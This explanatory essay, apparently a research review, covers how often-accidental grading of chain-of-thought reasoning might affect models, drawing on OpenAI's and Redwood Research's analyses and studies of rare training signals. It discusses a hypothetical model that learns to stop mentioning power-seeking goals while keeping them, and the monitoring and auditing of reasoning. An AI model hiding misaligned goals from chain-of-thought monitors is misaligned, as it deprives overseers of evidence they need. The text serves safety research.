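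OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Access to the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, uses three types of test to measure how monitorable a model is, and this measure stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. It then ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought, and various amounts of training did not change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

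### What an undetected grader effect could do

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deployment that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that an effect too small to detect in the grader could still matter over a very large training run.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed a small effect of access to the chain of thought. A grader with access agreed with one without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagreed on 3% of transcripts, the comparison could not rule out that access changed 1% of the scores.

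The review describes a scenario that fits all the published evidence. In 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model mentions its power-seeking goals, and the grader lowers the reward in those episodes only. The model learns to stop mentioning the goals. Nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the monitorability measure stays the same.

The penalty in this scenario occurs in 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, which is 1.5e-5. The review gives 1.5e-4, which would be correct for 1% instead of 0.1%. A footnote in the review also uses 1% to estimate that up to 1.5 billion tokens were affected, based on a guess that the whole run might have had ten trillion. With 0.1%, the estimate is up to 150 million.

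The correction weakens one of the review's main points, that this small fraction of the run may still be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of damaged monitorability has used. If episodes averaged 10,000 tokens, the fraction would be equivalent to 15,000 episodes instead of 150,000. But 15,000 episodes devoted to one behavior might still be enough to change it, given how large an effect a single update had in Gao and Gao's logic puzzle experiment.

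### The linear scaling estimate

The reviewer treats a rare penalty as a smaller amount of ordinary training, assuming that influence scales linearly. If the effect of the chain of thought on reward has a standard deviation 1/10,000 that of the total reward, then training on N episodes should change the chain of thought about as much as training on N/10,000 episodes in which the chain of thought determines the entire reward. The reviewer expects this for plain policy gradients at small learning rates and knows of no strong evidence against it, but says teams training frontier models probably know much more.

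This agrees with the expected update, which is proportional to f·c. For an effect confined to 1.5% of episodes, the estimate of the push has to use the standard deviation within those episodes, multiplied by 1.5%. Using the standard deviation over the whole run would overstate the push about eightfold, because for an effect that averages zero, it falls only to the square root of 1.5%, or about 12%, of its value in the affected episodes.

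Linear scaling is also more reliable for how often the effect occurs than for how large it is, because group normalization and Adam can both largely cancel its size.

The same number of penalties can have very different effects depending on the act rate q. Suppose the model could mention its goals in any episode with the affected grader and does so in one in 1,000. Then f is 1.5% and q is 0.1%. Alternatively, suppose the topic comes up in only one in 900 of those episodes, and the model mentions its goals in 90% of them. Then f is 1 in 60,000 and q is 90%. Both versions start with 1.5 penalties per 100,000 episodes. With c = 1, the equation for G gives these act rates on the average path:

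| Version | Starting act rate | After a learning-rate budget of 10,000 | After a budget of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip | 0.1% | 0.087% | 0.006% |
| Rare topic | 90% | 89.9% | 31% |

The larger budget nearly eliminates the occasional slip, but the model still mentions its goals in almost a third of the rare cases because the gradient signal is weak while q is close to 1.

A committed beyond-episode goal is more like the rare topic than the occasional slip. So even if accidental grading had suppressed occasional remarks, that would not show that equally rare penalties could suppress such a goal. If the grading had no effect on occasional remarks, a rare conflict would probably have even less effect on a committed goal, as long as the penalties were about equally large and the behaviors equally easy to change.

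Batch size complicates OpenAI's comparison of sample counts. Under plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, an affected episode moves the model more in a small batch than in a large one. If OpenAI's experiments used smaller batches, they applied more pressure than the comparison suggests, and the lack of change is more reassuring. Redwood Research separately objects that different properties of a chain of thought may respond to training at different speeds, so how confident the text sounds may be a poor guide to how often it mentions misaligned goals.

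### Suppressing a remark without changing the goal

The reviewer sees a roughly 3% chance that the accidental grading made OpenAI's models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning. Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to take damaging actions. The main harm would be losing evidence that the model was misaligned.

In terms of the earlier split between a goal and its exceptions, the model would have learned an exception for what it writes. Redwood Research's earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, gives a reason to expect this. It argues that training against the chain of thought mostly changes how often a model writes down reasoning it doesn't need to write down, and does less to improve its ability to reason without writing. A goal that guides behavior across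 many tasks may be much harder to remove than an unnecessary remark.

The post also describes an earlier error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 that affected under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of the run. Redwood Research thinks the error could still have influenced behavior, especially because it came late. The learning-rate budget alone gives late episodes no extra weight, so they have more influence only if later training tends to undo what earlier episodes taught.

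An audit of the grader's input for 100 random episodes would have had an over 99.9% chance of including an episode affected by the larger error, at a share of 8%, but at most a 1% chance of including one affected by the smaller error, at a share of 0.01%. The post suggests a more scalable test, in which developers alter the chain of thought, leave the rest of the episode unchanged, and check whether the reward changes. This would also measure the penalty size c for any remark they inserted.

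Comparing models from different developers can't show how much the accidents mattered. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that training has in effect optimized against the chains of thought of Anthropic's models. He does not think the accidents are the main cause, and suspects that Anthropic's models do not clearly separate their reasoning from their final output, so rewards for the output also affect the reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits from earlier training.

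### Facts that appear rarely in pretraining

Pretraining gives more precise evidence about rare signals, because researchers can insert a new fact and test the model after every update. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. Each batch had 2,048 sequences, so each of these passages appeared about once every 205,000 sequences, much more rarely than a conflict with f = 1/10,000.

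The model still learned from the invented facts. The probability it gave them jumped after each exposure, then declined until the next one, and the gains accumulated over the ten exposures. Each jump took several steps to peak because Adam's running average spreads an update over time. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo than in the 1-billion-parameter version, but no larger at later checkpoints than at earlier ones.

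These results support the idea that a rare gradient can accumulate even when nearly all the other data is unrelated. But predicting text gives a much more direct signal than reward, because every exposure contains the correct words. Chang and colleagues also measured small changes in log-probability averaged over many test sentences, and a change that is clear in the average may be too small to alter what the model does.

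Each gain shrank almost linearly with the logarithm of time, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 after an exposure as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues extrapolated this trend to zero to estimate when the gain would disappear. They infer that there is a longest useful interval between exposures, and hypothesize that a model can never learn a fact that appears at longer intervals, however long training lasts. They caution that the actual limit may differ from their estimate and probably varies between types of fact.

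The one-parameter model doesn't imply such a limit. In a flat direction, nothing erases past updates, so ten exposures have the same total effect whether they are 100 or 100,000 steps apart. The pull toward a fixed value considered earlier does erase them, but the average shift remains proportional to the frequency of exposures. For example, if the pull removes 0.1% of the shift at each step, spacing the exposures 10,000 steps apart instead of 1,000 reduces the average shift to one-tenth. A true cutoff requires the gain to vanish completely between exposures, so there would be no cutoff if forgetting leveled off before the gain reached zero.

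When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 128, each exposure produced a larger jump, as expected when a sequence has sixteen times the weight in its batch. But the gains faded faster, and the estimated time until they disappeared completely, measured in training tokens, was dozens of times shorter.

Repeating an identical passage produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it each time, but the model also forgot the repeated passage faster, and the two reached similar levels by the end. If the same is true of reward conflicts, repeating one conflict many times may look more effective right after each exposure than it turns out to be.

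The effect of a penalty may not fade the way a fact does. A fact depends on a specific association, which almost any unrelated change to the parameters could damage. In the one-parameter model, unrelated changes are as likely to lower the act rate as to raise it, so they don't systematically undo the penalty's effect. But if ordinary tasks keep requiring the goal and not the exception to it, the exception may fade while the goal remains. A goal that ordinary tasks never require might also fade.

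### Thresholds in data mixtures

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharper limit. They trained models on web text mixed with artificial biographies that gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. The mixing ratio r is the share of the training data made up of biographies.

A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, memorized almost none of them when r was between 0.1 and 0.25. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 0.3. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at r = 0.3 to 80% at r = 0.4. At r = 0.4, each biography accounted for only about one in 3.2 million tokens in the larger model's training mixture.

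A sharp rise like this could still fit the one-parameter model. Suppose supervised learning starts with log-odds of −10 for the correct answer, a probability of about 1 in 22,000. For a run of fixed length, the model then predicts that the final probability rises from 10% to 90% as the frequency increases by a factor of only 2.7. But it also predicts that a longer run can compensate for a lower frequency, so a threshold of 0.3 in one run should fall to about 0.02 in a run sixteen times as long.

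Gu and colleagues tested this by extending training at r = 0.2 from 32 billion to 512 billion tokens. The smaller model's accuracy stayed near zero even though it saw each biography about 3,000 times. In the shorter runs with r above 0.3, models were already learning after 300 to 450 exposures. As r fell from 0.8, the number of steps needed to reach a target accuracy at first grew in proportion to 1/r, as the one-parameter model predicts. Below about r = 0.4, it grew much faster. A power law fitted to the higher ratios underestimated the training time at r = 0.25 by a factor of more than 2.9, and an exponential fit underestimated it by a factor of more than 2.

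They explain the threshold by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, so training should use each unit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. When biographies are rare, storing them reduces the loss less than learning more about web text does. More training doesn't change this comparison. The remedies they tested include dropping some biographies at random, so that the others appear more often, and adding more compact versions of the text. Both helped models memorize significantly more biographies.

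Competition for capacity resembles the case in which everyday reward outweighs the penalty. A longer run doesn't help in either case. Something in the common data pushes against the rare signal, which creates a threshold that the one-parameter model with only a penalty doesn't have.

A single exception to a goal probably needs far less capacity than 320,000 biographies with five attributes each, so a large model is unlikely to run out of room for it. The capacity threshold is a greater concern if a model has to learn separate exceptions for very many kinds of conflict. Gu and colleagues also found the threshold when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points, so it isn't limited to memorization.

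Other measurements show a smoother relationship with frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalled it correctly after about 1.7 trillion tokens. This is compatible with sharp thresholds for individual facts, because an average over facts with different thresholds rises gradually. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked the facts that a model learned and forgot over intervals of 20,000 steps, concludes that frequency alone doesn't determine learning or forgetting. When a fact first appears and how the text refers to the people or things involved may also matter.

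### Rare events in reinforcement learning

Fact learning has no equivalent of the act rate. Reinforcement learning experiments are closer to reward conflicts in this respect, but most use small networks and events that are not very rare.

Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, trained an agent to choose a partner for a cooperative task. At each step the agent met one potential partner, who was willing to cooperate at all with probability p. The agent earned a reward, of at most 50, only when it and a partner agreed to work together, which ended the episode. The best strategy was to offer a large investment and wait for a partner who offered at least as much. They varied p from 1 to 0.1 and made the maximum episode length proportional to 1/p, so that the agent could expect up to 100 meetings with willing partners at every value of p.

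They compared PPO with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which computes no gradient. CMA-ES tries 14 randomly varied sets of parameters, scores each on one episode, and shifts toward those that scored best. With p = 1, all the methods came close to the maximum. With p = 0.1, the average scores were:

| Method | Score at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 46.2 |
| PPO, larger network | 35.7 |
| PPO, smaller network | 24.9 |

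Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the lower final scores to learning steps with zero reward, which give PPO little gradient information. But the expected update alone doesn't explain those scores. PPO learned from batches of 4,000 steps, so at p = 0.1 each batch contained about a tenth as many willing partners. Longer episodes also meant up to ten times as many batches over the run. Ten times as many updates would offset the tenfold lower frequency, leaving the total expected update unchanged.

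Background noise could explain the gap. If the steps with unwilling partners add noise, making ten times as many updates increases the accumulated noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, without changing the expected push. These steps probably do add some noise, because rewards were undiscounted and an agent's earlier choices could get credit for a payoff they did not affect.

Runs with the smaller PPO network also tended to settle either above 40 or on a plateau around 30, and fewer escaped the plateau as p fell. A lower frequency therefore reduced the chance of finding the better strategy as well as slowing improvement. The three-action example by Mei and colleagues had a similar plateau even with exact gradients.

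The success of CMA-ES does not show that evolution strategies are unaffected by rare conflicts in general, because CMA-ES scored whole episodes and the experiment kept the expected number of willing partners per episode the same. If only one episode in 10,000 contained a conflict, nearly every comparison between parameter settings would provide no information about it, and CMA-ES would also need many more episodes.

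NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, directly varied how often a penalty occurred. One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, the simulated runner described earlier. Whenever it exceeded a speed limit, it lost 50 points with probability 3%, 5% or 10%. Their method, EVAC, fits a statistical curve to the worst outcomes, so that the agent can estimate rare losses from little data. They compared it with an existing risk-averse method, RAAC-TD3. The table shows the percentage of time each agent spent over the speed limit, with the standard deviation across trained agents:

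| Penalty rate | EVAC | RAAC-TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.4 ± 5.0 | 30 ± 12 |
| 5% | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 41 ± 17 |
| 10% | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 14 ± 6 |

EVAC agents broke the limit less often as penalties became more common. The late-training formula, q ≈ 1/(f·c·η·T), predicts that violations should fall by a factor of 3.3 as the penalty rate rises from 3% to 10%, but they fell by a factor of six. The difference is not meaningful, given only three to five agents per setting and the large spread at 3%. RAAC-TD3 agents did not improve consistently, since they spent more time over the limit at a penalty rate of 5% than at 3%.

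The experiment differs from a reward conflict in three ways. Both methods optimize the worst outcomes instead of the average reward, so they give rare penalties more weight than a plain policy gradient would. The runner could also exceed the limit at almost any step and only the punishment was random, so the penalty rate isn't the trigger frequency f. Finally, at a rate of 3%, the penalty for speeding averaged 1.5 points per step, about as much as a typical EVAC agent earned per step, whereas a conflict with f = 1/10,000 and c = 1 lowers the average reward per episode by at most one ten-thousandth of the reward range.
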